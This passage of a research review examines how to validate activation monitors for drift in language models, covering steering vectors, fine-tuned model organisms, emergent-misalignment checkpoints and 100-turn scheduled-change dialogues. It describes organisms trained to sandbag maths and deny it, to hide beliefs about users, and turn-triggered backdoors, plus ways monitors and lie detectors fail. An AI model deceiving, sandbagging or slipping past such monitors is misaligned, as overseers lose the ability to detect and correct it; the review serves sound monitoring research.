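Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two ends in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They set each direction's strength so that all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the plain difference of averages than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

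A direction may therefore work well for monitoring even if it steers poorly. It may also carry information that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested three models, removing from each a direction linked to giving in under pressure. Removing the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 on the paper's measure of probe quality had no effect on the behaviour, although even 0.632 was significantly better than chance. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a general cut-off, but the results show that a probe can be statistically significant without detecting anything that drives the behaviour.

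### Conversation probes checked by steering

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) is the most relevant validation study. It built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, and tracked the scores over 100 ten-turn conversations per model. It mainly tested whether models can rate their own states, so it had to validate the probes first.

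For each probe, they took the opening messages of 20 conversations and generated two replies to each, one steered towards the trait and one away from it. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, saw each pair in random order and picked the reply that sounded, for example, happier. Its choice matched the steering in 63% to 97% of pairs across the 32 combinations of model and trait, with a median of 82% (chance is 50%). Because the judge saw only text, this test avoids the circularity described above and shows that the directions influence what the models write. But these were single replies with no earlier conversation, so the test couldn't show whether a score at turn 8 was right.

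The researchers therefore added a test inside the conversations. They regenerated replies at 100 turns per model under instructions such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible," then deleted the instruction and read the probe on the new reply. This is re-reading with an instruction in place of a steering vector. Replies scored higher under the instruction to express the trait than under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations, significantly in 31. The median gap ranged from 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations of the ordinary scores, depending on the trait.

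These gaps are much larger than the changes that arose during the conversations. From turn 1 to turn 10, wellbeing, interest and focus scores fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations on average, and impulsivity rose by 0.64. Under the normal approximation used earlier, a gap of 2 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.92, but a shift of 0.33 gives only 0.59 and one of 0.64 gives 0.67. A probe can easily distinguish a reply written to be as happy as possible from one written to be as sad as possible, and still be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular conversation has drifted by turn 10. The conversations have no separate labels, so it is unclear whether the small changes were drift in the models' state or ordinary differences between early and late turns.

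Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than a state independent of the conversation. Neither validation test could separate these two possibilities. This would be a minor problem for a monitor meant to catch openly gloomy replies, but a much bigger one for a monitor meant to catch a change that does not show in the replies.

### Can a prompt produce a steered state?

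A deployed monitor reads activations that come from text. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the activations that steering creates, so success on steered episodes might be irrelevant to deployment.

The proof relies on the fact that a model has a finite vocabulary and context length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and adding a steering vector to one of them will almost never give exactly another.

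To make this rigorous, take a steered run and some candidate prompt, and let g be the squared distance between the steered activation and the one that the candidate produces naturally:

g(Θ, v) = ‖F(candidate; Θ) − (F(original; Θ) + v)‖²

Here Θ stands for all the model's parameters, F is the activation the model computes, and the steering strength is absorbed into v. A match means g = 0. With the smooth functions the theorem assumes, g is *real-analytic*, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So if g is nonzero for even one choice of Θ and v, a random draw gives a match with probability zero. For random vectors, such a choice exists with v = 0, because g is then the distance between two different prompts' activations, which earlier work had shown isn't always zero.

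Researchers usually compute real steering vectors as a difference between two average activations, rather than drawing them at random. The argument still works because those averages are also real-analytic functions of the parameters, and the paper constructs a suitable example of Θ. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token, but the two runs would then almost surely separate at the next token.

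"Almost surely" here means with probability 1 over the random numbers from which training begins, and the property still holds after any finite number of training steps. The theorem doesn't cover the rounding caused by storing a model's numbers at low precision, although an experiment with a 4-bit model gave similar results.

The experiments used three models with at most about 1 billion parameters each. Of the two steering vectors, one suppressed refusals and the other induced an "evil" persona, and the researchers sampled ten prompts for each. They tried to recover the prompts from activations with an algorithm that tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.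 When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead of an exact match, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally.

They also tried to reach the steered state with text, by placing up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, the small Llama model often complied, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. This result may be more useful to an evaluator than the theorem, because it suggests that a model can behave similarly with different internal states. It isn't conclusive, since a long prefix of almost any kind would probably change the activations.

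### How much does the mismatch matter?

The theorem by itself is a weak objection to steered test episodes. It would apply equally to a steering vector a billion times shorter than usual, which would make no practical difference to any monitor. It also relies on different prompts almost surely producing different activations, so every new conversation with a real user produces activations that the monitor has never processed. A monitor can still work if the new activations are close enough to the old ones. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

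*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. It classes a departure as harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and as "pernicious" if it produces the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that both kinds can be the same distance from natural activations, so distance alone may not distinguish them.

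There is some direct evidence that effective steering can change activations far more than they change naturally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical change that occurs naturally when the prompt contains correct examples of the task, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. Shortening the vectors to natural length removed almost all of the effect. They had selected one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they steered a single token at a single layer, so gentler steering over a whole conversation might need smaller vectors. Still, a monitor can hardly miss a change 26 times the natural size if the monitor's direction overlaps with the vector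 at all.

Shih and colleagues also subtracted the vector at later layers. When they did so soon after adding it, the effect vanished, so the model had apparently not turned the vector into a lasting state of its own. Real drift may differ in this respect because it arises from a conversation that stays in the model's context. When a researcher stops steering, only what has already entered the context can sustain the change.

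Other results are more encouraging. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers pull nearby points towards the regions where natural activations lie. At the best layers, a simple measurement separated natural activations from randomly generated ones with the same mean and covariance, with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997. The random activations became more like natural ones as they passed through further layers. The AUROC figures don't show how easy steered activations are to recognise. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals fell in one such region and compliant replies in another, and moving a single token's activation into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. At least for refusal, steering can therefore move activations into a region that the model also reaches naturally.

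The path along which activations are steered matters as well as the endpoint, especially if the evaluator wants drift to build up gradually. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied the days of the week, which Llama 3.1 8B represents roughly as a loop. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the loop, where natural activations don't occur. Steering along such lines made the model's most likely answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Steering along a curve fitted to natural activations moved the answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

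A schedule that slowly raises λ moves the activations along a straight line. The end point may resemble a drifted model while the earlier turns, which an early-warning monitor depends on, resemble nothing that happens in deployment. Following a curve would be better, but the researchers were able to fit one because weekdays, months, letters and ages have a known order. Nobody appears to have an equivalent order for the slide from a helpful assistant to a flattering or reckless one. An evaluator could first collect natural examples of the same drift and check whether steered activations pass close to them, although this again requires labelled examples.

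### Drift induced through text

Researchers can avoid unreachable states by causing drift with text. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a model fixed constraints, then adds instructions that increasingly conflict with them. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit at turns 2 and 3 and returned to it after a reminder at turn 4. A program can check a word limit, so the turn where the model fails is known, but the internal change could have started earlier. *DialFork* (2026) splits a dialogue at a known turn, after which one version goes off track, and tests whether detectors can find that turn. A detector that always guesses the first turn is off by 5.64 turns on average and flags every faulty dialogue, so a good score requires few false alarms as well as a small error.

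A more realistic method is to let a model continue a history in which another model has already drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund whose managing agent had instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to care about the environment. They measured drift at each step from the money invested:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

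Drift is 0.3 when 70% of the budget is in line with the goal and 30% is against it. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, while newer models' drift stayed close to zero. The newer models then started from one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted histories and managed the fund for another ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

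All the activations in such a run come from text, so the theorem about steering doesn't apply. But the researcher now controls the transcript, not the model's internal state. The same history produced drift in one model and none in another, so a drifted transcript can't be used to label the model that receives it as drifted. The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent was instructed to put insured patients first but was under pressure to treat the sickest first. When models took over a history in which the agent had given in to that pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. "Drift" here means departing from the instructions, and many people would prefer an agent that did so.

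The study measured investments and patient queues but did not read activations. It could be extended to test a monitor on Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public. A useful monitor would have to distinguish a model that has adopted the drift from one that has only read about it. Comparing runs of the same model would be the best test, since Menon and colleagues found that most models behaved quite differently from run to run. However, runs that begin with identical text have identical activations at the moment of takeover, so a monitor could tell them apart only after new market data or different replies had changed the text.

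## Drift built in by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a researcher more control over how a model responds than a drifted transcript does, because it changes the model itself rather than only what the model reads. For example, a researcher can train a copy of an ordinary model to flatter users reliably. The trained copy is a model organism, and the untouched original, or *base model*, is kept for comparison. An evaluator can measure how often the organism flatters, run both models through the same conversations, and check whether the monitor scores them differently.

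A model fine-tuned to show a behaviour usually shows it from the first turn, whereas drift develops within an episode. The model can be labelled as having the behaviour, but there is no onset to label. If it is equally flattering throughout a conversation, a monitor that compares each turn with the start of that conversation should not raise an alarm, so the lack of an alarm wouldn't count against the monitor.

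### Changed weights and changed text

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Let a(x; W) be the activation that a model with weights W computes after reading the text x. Fine-tuning from W₀ to W₁ keeps the text fixed and changes the activation by

a(x; W₁) − a(x; W₀)

Drift between turns 1 and 40 of a conversation keeps the weights fixed and changes the activation by

a(x₄₀; W₀) − a(x₁; W₀)

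The advantage of having both models read the same text is that topic, the main doubt about the Assistant Axis, can't explain a difference between them. The evaluator only has to feed the organism's conversation to the base model, because the two would soon write different replies if each continued on its own. But changes from fine-tuning may not resemble drift that arises over a long episode. As with steering, the base model may never reach the organism's internal states just by reading text.

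Fine-tuning is a better match for drift in systems that update a model's weights during use, a technique called test-time training, because drift in these systems could be a change of weights during an episode. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) found that such updates can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when they use only the user's own prompt and no harmful training data.

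Model organisms whose behaviour changes late in an episode would also help validate drift monitors. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) show that an attacker can train a model to change its behaviour at a set turn or once the conversation reaches a certain length. We would know when such a model's behaviour changes, but no published study appears to have used one to test a drift monitor. The change is also a trained reaction to position in the conversation and lacks the gradual build-up that an early-warning monitor is meant to detect.

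### One behaviour, seven training methods

Two model organisms can behave alike yet differ greatly in how easy their internals are to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms to test how much the training method matters. They trained each one from a small open model, either OLMo2-1B or Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when food comes up, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

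Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. They train it on transcripts that show the quirk, on synthetic documents such as news articles that contain it, or on pairs of answers in which the preferred one has it. Each kind of data is used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, adds the quirk to the data for OLMo's original preference-training stage. It is meant to imitate a quirk that arises by accident during development.

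An organism that shows its quirk more often might be easier to read for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates when the relevant subject came up. On new prompts, the rates for nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of replies on average.

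They then tried four tools that read activations. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another was the *logit lens*, which translates the activations at a layer into the words they would favour if the model stopped computing there. Although the versions had matched behaviour, the tools did far better on some than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Integrated training was the most consistent, and its organisms were usually among the hardest to read.

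Diluting the training data with unrelated data is a common way to make model organisms harder to read, but its effect was inconsistent. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, dilution lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

*Distillation*, in which a fresh model learns the quirk from an existing organism's answers, had a much larger effect. An investigating model using the activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones with matched behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model. A distilled organism learns from answers in another model's ordinary style, so it may lack those traces. If so, a monitor that does well on standard organisms may be detecting the style of their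 training data.

Reshuffling the training data changed the results little, so the spread probably isn't due to luck in individual training runs. But this test covered only the cake quirk, which the tools generally read poorly. The models were also small and the quirks benign.

None of the four tools is a drift monitor. They had to reveal what the quirk was, mostly in settings unrelated to it. A monitor reads activations while the unwanted behaviour is happening and only has to raise an alarm, so its results might vary less. Still, matching two organisms' behaviour doesn't ensure that they are equally hard to read. An evaluator who measures a monitor's recall on organisms from a single training method can't tell how much of the result is due to that method.

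### Organisms damaged by their training

Fine-tuning can also harm a model in ways that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking for such damage before using an organism as a test case. They compare it with its base model on the following measures:

- how often it shows the behaviour with the trigger present, and how often without it;
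- its score on a general knowledge test;
- the quality of its ordinary chat replies, as rated by an LLM judge;
- whether a judge can tell its written reasoning on maths problems from the base model's, where 50% accuracy means that it can't;
- whether the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary web text reveals what the fine-tuning was for.

All eleven earlier projects in their survey had measured the behaviour, but none had fully reported chat quality.

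Fine-tuning can severely damage a model's chat and reasoning abilities. In one released collection, Gemma models were trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and to answer with a single word. They scored 85.7% as high as the base model on chat and 46.7% as high on natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with preference pairs, which repaired much of the damage. Where knowledge and chat quality recovered most, the logit lens also tended to improve most at helping an agent work out the hidden rule.

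A similar pattern held across 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the correlation between an organism's knowledge score and the logit lens's success was 0.76. Two of the cake organisms each showed their quirk about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself uselessly in ordinary chat while the other replied normally. Words related to the quirk appeared more often in the logit lens's output for the organism that replied normally, so a damaged organism can make a tool look worse than it is.

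Damage does not always have this effect, so evaluators cannot assume that results on damaged organisms are pessimistic. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women or a low dosage for Asian patients. A refined version of the logit lens recovered more about the racial bias from organisms that kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). For the gender bias, it recovered less from organisms that kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). The two correlations use different measures of health, and neither proves that damage caused the difference.

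A drift monitor's result on an organism may be too high because the training left an obvious trace, or too low because the training damaged the model. An evaluator who measures 80% recall therefore can't treat that figure as an upper or lower bound on recall for real drift. Testing on organisms from several training methods, including distilled ones, at least shows how much the result varies. The validation measures help remove the worst cases, though a model can pass them all and still differ from one that drifted naturally. Even sensible repairs can have side effects. For example, adding general chat data made the medical organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because they picked up bullet-point formatting from the new data.

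### A graded series of test models

Real drift may be slight, whereas an organism usually has its behaviour at full strength. To preserve more of the base model's abilities, Wang and colleagues mix its weights with the organism's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the base model, W₁ is the organism, and q runs from 0 to 1. The formula equals W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀), so q scales the change made by fine-tuning. When that change is stored as a separate add-on to the weights, as is common, changing one setting produces a new model without further training.

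An evaluator could use this to make test models at q = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and run the same conversations through each. The evaluator could then find the smallest change that a monitor detects at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The weights could also change during an episode, with q at zero until turn 19 and rising from turn 20. This would label when the drift begins, although the model would have to reprocess the earlier conversation after each change. No published study appears to have tested a drift monitor in either way.

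It is tempting to read q as the amount of drift, so that q = 0.5 means half drifted. A toy model with two weights in series shows why this is wrong. Suppose that the model's output is the product of its weights, and that fine-tuning moves one from 1 to 2 and the other from 1 to 0. At a given q the output is

(1 + q)(1 − q) = 1 − q²

The output falls from 1 to 0 over the whole range, but at q = 0.5, when the weights have moved halfway, it has fallen only a quarter of the way, to 0.75. A real language model has many more layers and non-linear steps, so its activations and behaviour can follow almost any curve.

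In one of the medical organisms, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 had no noticeable effect on the biased behaviour, which appeared in 72% of test cases at q = 1 and 74% to 76% at the slightly lower settings. The behaviour's frequency fell below the researchers' minimum only at q = 0.6 and under. Over the same series, the model's medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the base model's. An evaluator who used q as the label would therefore record less drift at 0.8 than at 1, although the behaviour was the same. It is better to measure both the behaviour and the activations at every setting and use q only to generate the models.

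*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that activations important for safety can reorganise during fine-tuning even when the weights are constrained.

### Monitors tested during fine-tuning

Researchers can also save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during fine-tuning instead of mixing two finished models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints to test a monitor for *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, to start misbehaving on unrelated questions too.

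Their monitor uses seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, which they compute from the model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they run the same 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations at the last token before the reply, and project the average onto each direction. They subtract the starting values to measure how far the model has moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs uses these seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. To get the labels, the researchers had the model answer test questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

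On 468 checkpoints from training data new to the monitor, it missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised an alarm on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. This is one of the strongest results for any monitor of internal change, but checkpoints from the same run are similar, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent checkpoints would. They come from 36 training runs on four models, and only 12 of the runs never became dangerous. The monitor raised no alarms in those 12, but with so few runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is still about 22% per run.

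The monitor also gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor mainly as a way to decide, with little computation, when to run a full behavioural test.

The size of the change in weights, which is what q controls within one organism, was a poor substitute for the seven directions. A monitor that used this size alone missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 16.7% of safe ones. Giving it the size of each layer's change reduced the misses to 17.1%.

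Nghiem and colleagues also ran a control that drift studies could copy. They trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In the Llama and Qwen models, the harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did. A monitor that only measured distance could not easily have distinguished the two kinds of training. The monitor with seven directions missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints in this test and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

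The monitor had a clean starting point, identical prompts at every reading and examples of the same model going wrong. A monitor in a live conversation reads different text at each turn and may also lack the other two. A version fitted to smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Even after refitting, it failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. A drift monitor would have the same problem in an episode that starts in an abnormal state, because it would use that state as its baseline.

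Ordinary task training can also cause internal shifts. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 aspects of alignment and found that changes in behaviour came with changes along related directions in the activations.

### When behaviour and internal readings disagree

The GPT-4o labels in that study are behavioural proxies, and they would have failed badly on a model that reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The behavioural test measured whether the model would decline chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need. It used 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another language model classified the replies.

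Kaplan ran the test with the model's reasoning on and off, and also took internal readings using Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The behavioural figures below are changes in the percentage of acceptable answers, compared with a model trained only on correct advice. The internal reading is the power-seeking projection, as a share of its shift at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
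|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Behaviour, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading (% of full shift) | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

At 75% harmful data, the model looked normal with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers far less often, and its internal reading had moved most of the way. An evaluator who labelled the model by its replies with reasoning on would count an alarm as false. Allowing 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the model had finished, reduced the behavioural change at this dose from about 21 points to 5. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model wasn't reasoning with bad intentions and then giving good answers.

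This doesn't make the internal reading the true label. Kaplan measured it on the prompt, before any reasoning, so it reflects what the model tends to do when it answers without reasoning first. If an operator only runs the model with reasoning, its users might be safe at 75%, and the alarm would be premature at best.

The internal readings also changed after harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, although the model's behaviour on this test did not get worse. A monitor that compared each model only with the original would have registered most of the change before the data contained any harmful answers. The readings for different traits also shifted at different rates, so no single figure describes how far such a model has drifted. At 25% harmful data, the harmlessness reading had covered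 54% of its full shift and the power-seeking reading 20%, though the harmlessness figure is noisier.

Repeating a fine-tune with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20% of the full shift, while resampling the test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. Evaluators who train one model organism per condition and calculate their uncertainty from the prompts alone will be much too confident.

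Kaplan also compared changing a model's weights with changing its prompt. The unmodified Qwen received 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt, written as if it had given the answers itself. With reasoning on, it behaved almost the same as it did after 100 correct exchanges, and any difference was probably smaller than 2.5 points. Fine-tuning on entirely harmful data had caused a 12-point drop under the same setting. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used 6,000 examples, each seen twice, and reasoning may have hidden an effect of the prompt. But it shows that the same kind of material can change a model's behaviour through training and have little effect when it is only in the conversation. After the harmful exchanges, the model did leave 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it used up its token allowance on reasoning, while it left none unanswered after the correct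 exchanges.

### Does the organism believe what its label claims?

Some labels describe more than behaviour, since an organism labelled as hiding a belief must actually hold that belief. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of this in most existing organisms, so they trained 13 of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some believe that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at maths questions asked in English and deny doing so.

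To make a model organism, the researchers described the hidden behaviour in a system prompt and collected the base model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to these transcripts. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the corrected transcripts.

They checked for the belief by reading the organism's written reasoning, and discarded any transcript in which the belief didn't clearly appear. Since the training had included such reasoning, the organism might have been repeating it, so they also set new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, and the verb ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of these cases for the older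 Qwen version and 78% for the newer. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles that disguised the maths.

The translation test is a good template for drift studies. A model organism meant to represent a flattering or reckless state should also show that state in tasks unlike its training data. Otherwise, the monitor may be detecting a memorised response.

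Existing lie detectors did much worse on these organisms than on models prompted to lie. The three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted models, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, and 0.5 is chance. One of these detectors still scored 0.85 when a system prompt made the ordinary Qwen models keep the gender secret, so its lower score on the fine-tuned versions seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected test cases in which the reasoning was revealing.

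Weak detectors caused part of the drop. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained stronger probes on a much larger collection of false statements and tested them on seven of these organisms and a new one. The probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, just over 0.8 on the two gender organisms, and only 0.63 on the maths organism.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it without context. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier check, because a model could plan to fail each maths problem it meets and still have no general belief that it does so. But revising labels after a detector has disagreed with them is risky. If researchers question only those labels, the detector will look better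 whether or not it works. The supporting evidence here included activation oracles, which also read the model's internal state.

Their new organism may be the most useful for testing drift monitors. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. When the prompt marks the user as a free customer, the model behaves like the original. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of the corresponding denials to free customers. The weights were the same, so the text determined the model's state, as it does in real drift.

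An evaluator could have the customer upgrade at turn 20 and use that turn as the onset label, without changing the weights. The organism would first need training on such changes, because it has only learned to respond to the customer's status in the system prompt. The evaluator would also have to run the base model through the same episodes to measure how much the mention of an upgrade alone changes the monitor's score.

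## Scheduled changes in 100-turn dialogues

The customer's upgrade at turn 20 would be a scheduled change. Like gradual steering, it has a known onset, but it uses ordinary text and doesn't directly change the model's activations or weights. The most developed example is CDR-Stream, a set of 100-turn dialogues that Ali Şenol built for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Its monitors track the quality of the model's answers, not its activations, so we can't infer from their results how well an activation monitor would do. We can still use the same design to test one, with changes at known turns, matching dialogues without changes, and an exact answer to check at every turn.

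### An exact answer at every turn

In each dialogue, the user updates the model on a budget, the stock of several warehouses, the containers in a laboratory or the milestones of a project. In every turn, the user reports one or more events and asks a question. At turn 7, for instance, the user reports that warehouse B has received 40 crates of part X, and at turn 8 asks how many crates of part X it now holds. If it held 25 before, the answer is 65. A program tracks the same events and calculates the right answer, so nobody has to judge the reply.

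The scheduled changes are changes in difficulty. A question becomes harder when it involves more quantities, more events or more irrelevant sentences. Since models differ in ability, Şenol first tested each one on single questions and looked for levels at which it would get roughly 75% to 92% right (easy), 60% to 78% (medium) or 35% to 65% (hard). He then wrote six dialogues per model for each of five scenarios:

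| Scenario | Turns at which difficulty changes |
|---|---|
| Easy throughout | none |
| Hard throughout | none |
| Easy, then medium, then hard | 34 and 68 |
| Easy, then hard | 51 |
| Easy, then hard, then easy again | 34 and 67 |

Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each had 18 changing and 12 stationary dialogues. Every dialogue ran in two versions. In one, the model received the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers. In the other, the program replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state and then added the new turn.

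As with scripted users, the schedule shows when the questions changed but doesn't establish when the model changed. An activation monitor might also react to the wording of the harder questions, much as the Assistant Axis reacts to the topic. Using this design to validate a drift monitor would require scheduling a more relevant change, such as a user starting to press for agreement at turn 34, and checking separately that the model's behaviour changed in response.

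### Counting a detection

Şenol measured six qualities of the answers. Measuring accuracy requires the right answer, which an operator wouldn't have. Two of the other qualities can be measured from the model's text alone. *Coherence* is high when consecutive steps of the model's reasoning don't contradict each other, and *stability* is high when the model uses similar wording across several attempts at the same question.

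The main monitor averages one of these measures over the last 20 turns and passes the average to a standard detector such as CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the normal level until the total crosses a threshold. The threshold is chosen from the stationary dialogues alone and is the most sensitive one that raises an alarm in at most 5% of them. For a change at turn c, an alarm between turn c and turn c + 33 counts as a detection, and an alarm before turn c counts as false. Şenol calls a signal an early warning only if, across models, it also comes before the alarm based on accuracy and stays within the false-alarm limit.

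A 33-turn window is generous in a 100-turn dialogue. When difficulty changes at turns 34 and 68, every turn from 34 to the end lies within 33 turns of the latest change, so a monitor that raised alarms at random would often seem to have detected a change. The stationary dialogues are therefore essential for measuring how often the monitor raises an alarm when no change has occurred.

This monitor missed every shift in the synthetic streams because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the first 20 averages. In two of the three scenarios with changes, the first change came at turn 34, so the monitor could not detect it until at least six turns later, however large it was. The monitor also could not raise a false alarm before that change, so the absence of one would not show that it avoids false alarms.

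### The normal period was drifting

With the full transcript, all three models answered about 60% of the questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. This happened even in the easy stationary dialogues, where the questions stayed easy. In those dialogues, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the transcript and 82% to 86% with the summary.

The dialogues meant to define normal behaviour had therefore been getting worse from the start. Most versions of the accuracy monitor could not keep false alarms to 5% at any threshold, and the other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

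It isn't clear what caused the collapse. The summary is shorter than the transcript, contains none of the model's earlier mistakes and is always correct, and any of these differences could have helped. The collapse may also be limited to weaker models. Şenol tried a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, but couldn't include it because even the hardest questions were too easy for it.

Still, the result exposes a serious weakness in scheduled changes as ground truth. The schedule guarantees a change at turn 34, but not that the earlier turns were stable. If a model's internal state has been moving since turn 1, a monitor that uses the early turns as its baseline will treat the movement as normal, and a better monitor that raises an alarm at turn 15 will be marked wrong. Here the exact answers revealed the problem. In a conversation about grief, which has no exact answers, an evaluator could easily have taken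 the first 33 turns as normal.

Coherence and stability can be scored without an answer key, but they would not have revealed the collapse in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can reason consistently from a wrong stock figure. It is not yet known whether its activations would reveal the error, but the weights of Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B are public, so someone could run the same dialogues on those models and record their activations.

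Replacing the transcript with the summary gives a stable baseline, but each request then contains only the current state and the latest turn, so nothing from earlier turns can build up. That is fine for testing a change detector. But a drift monitor has to tell harmful build-up from harmless build-up, so testing one also requires long histories in which the model stays normal.

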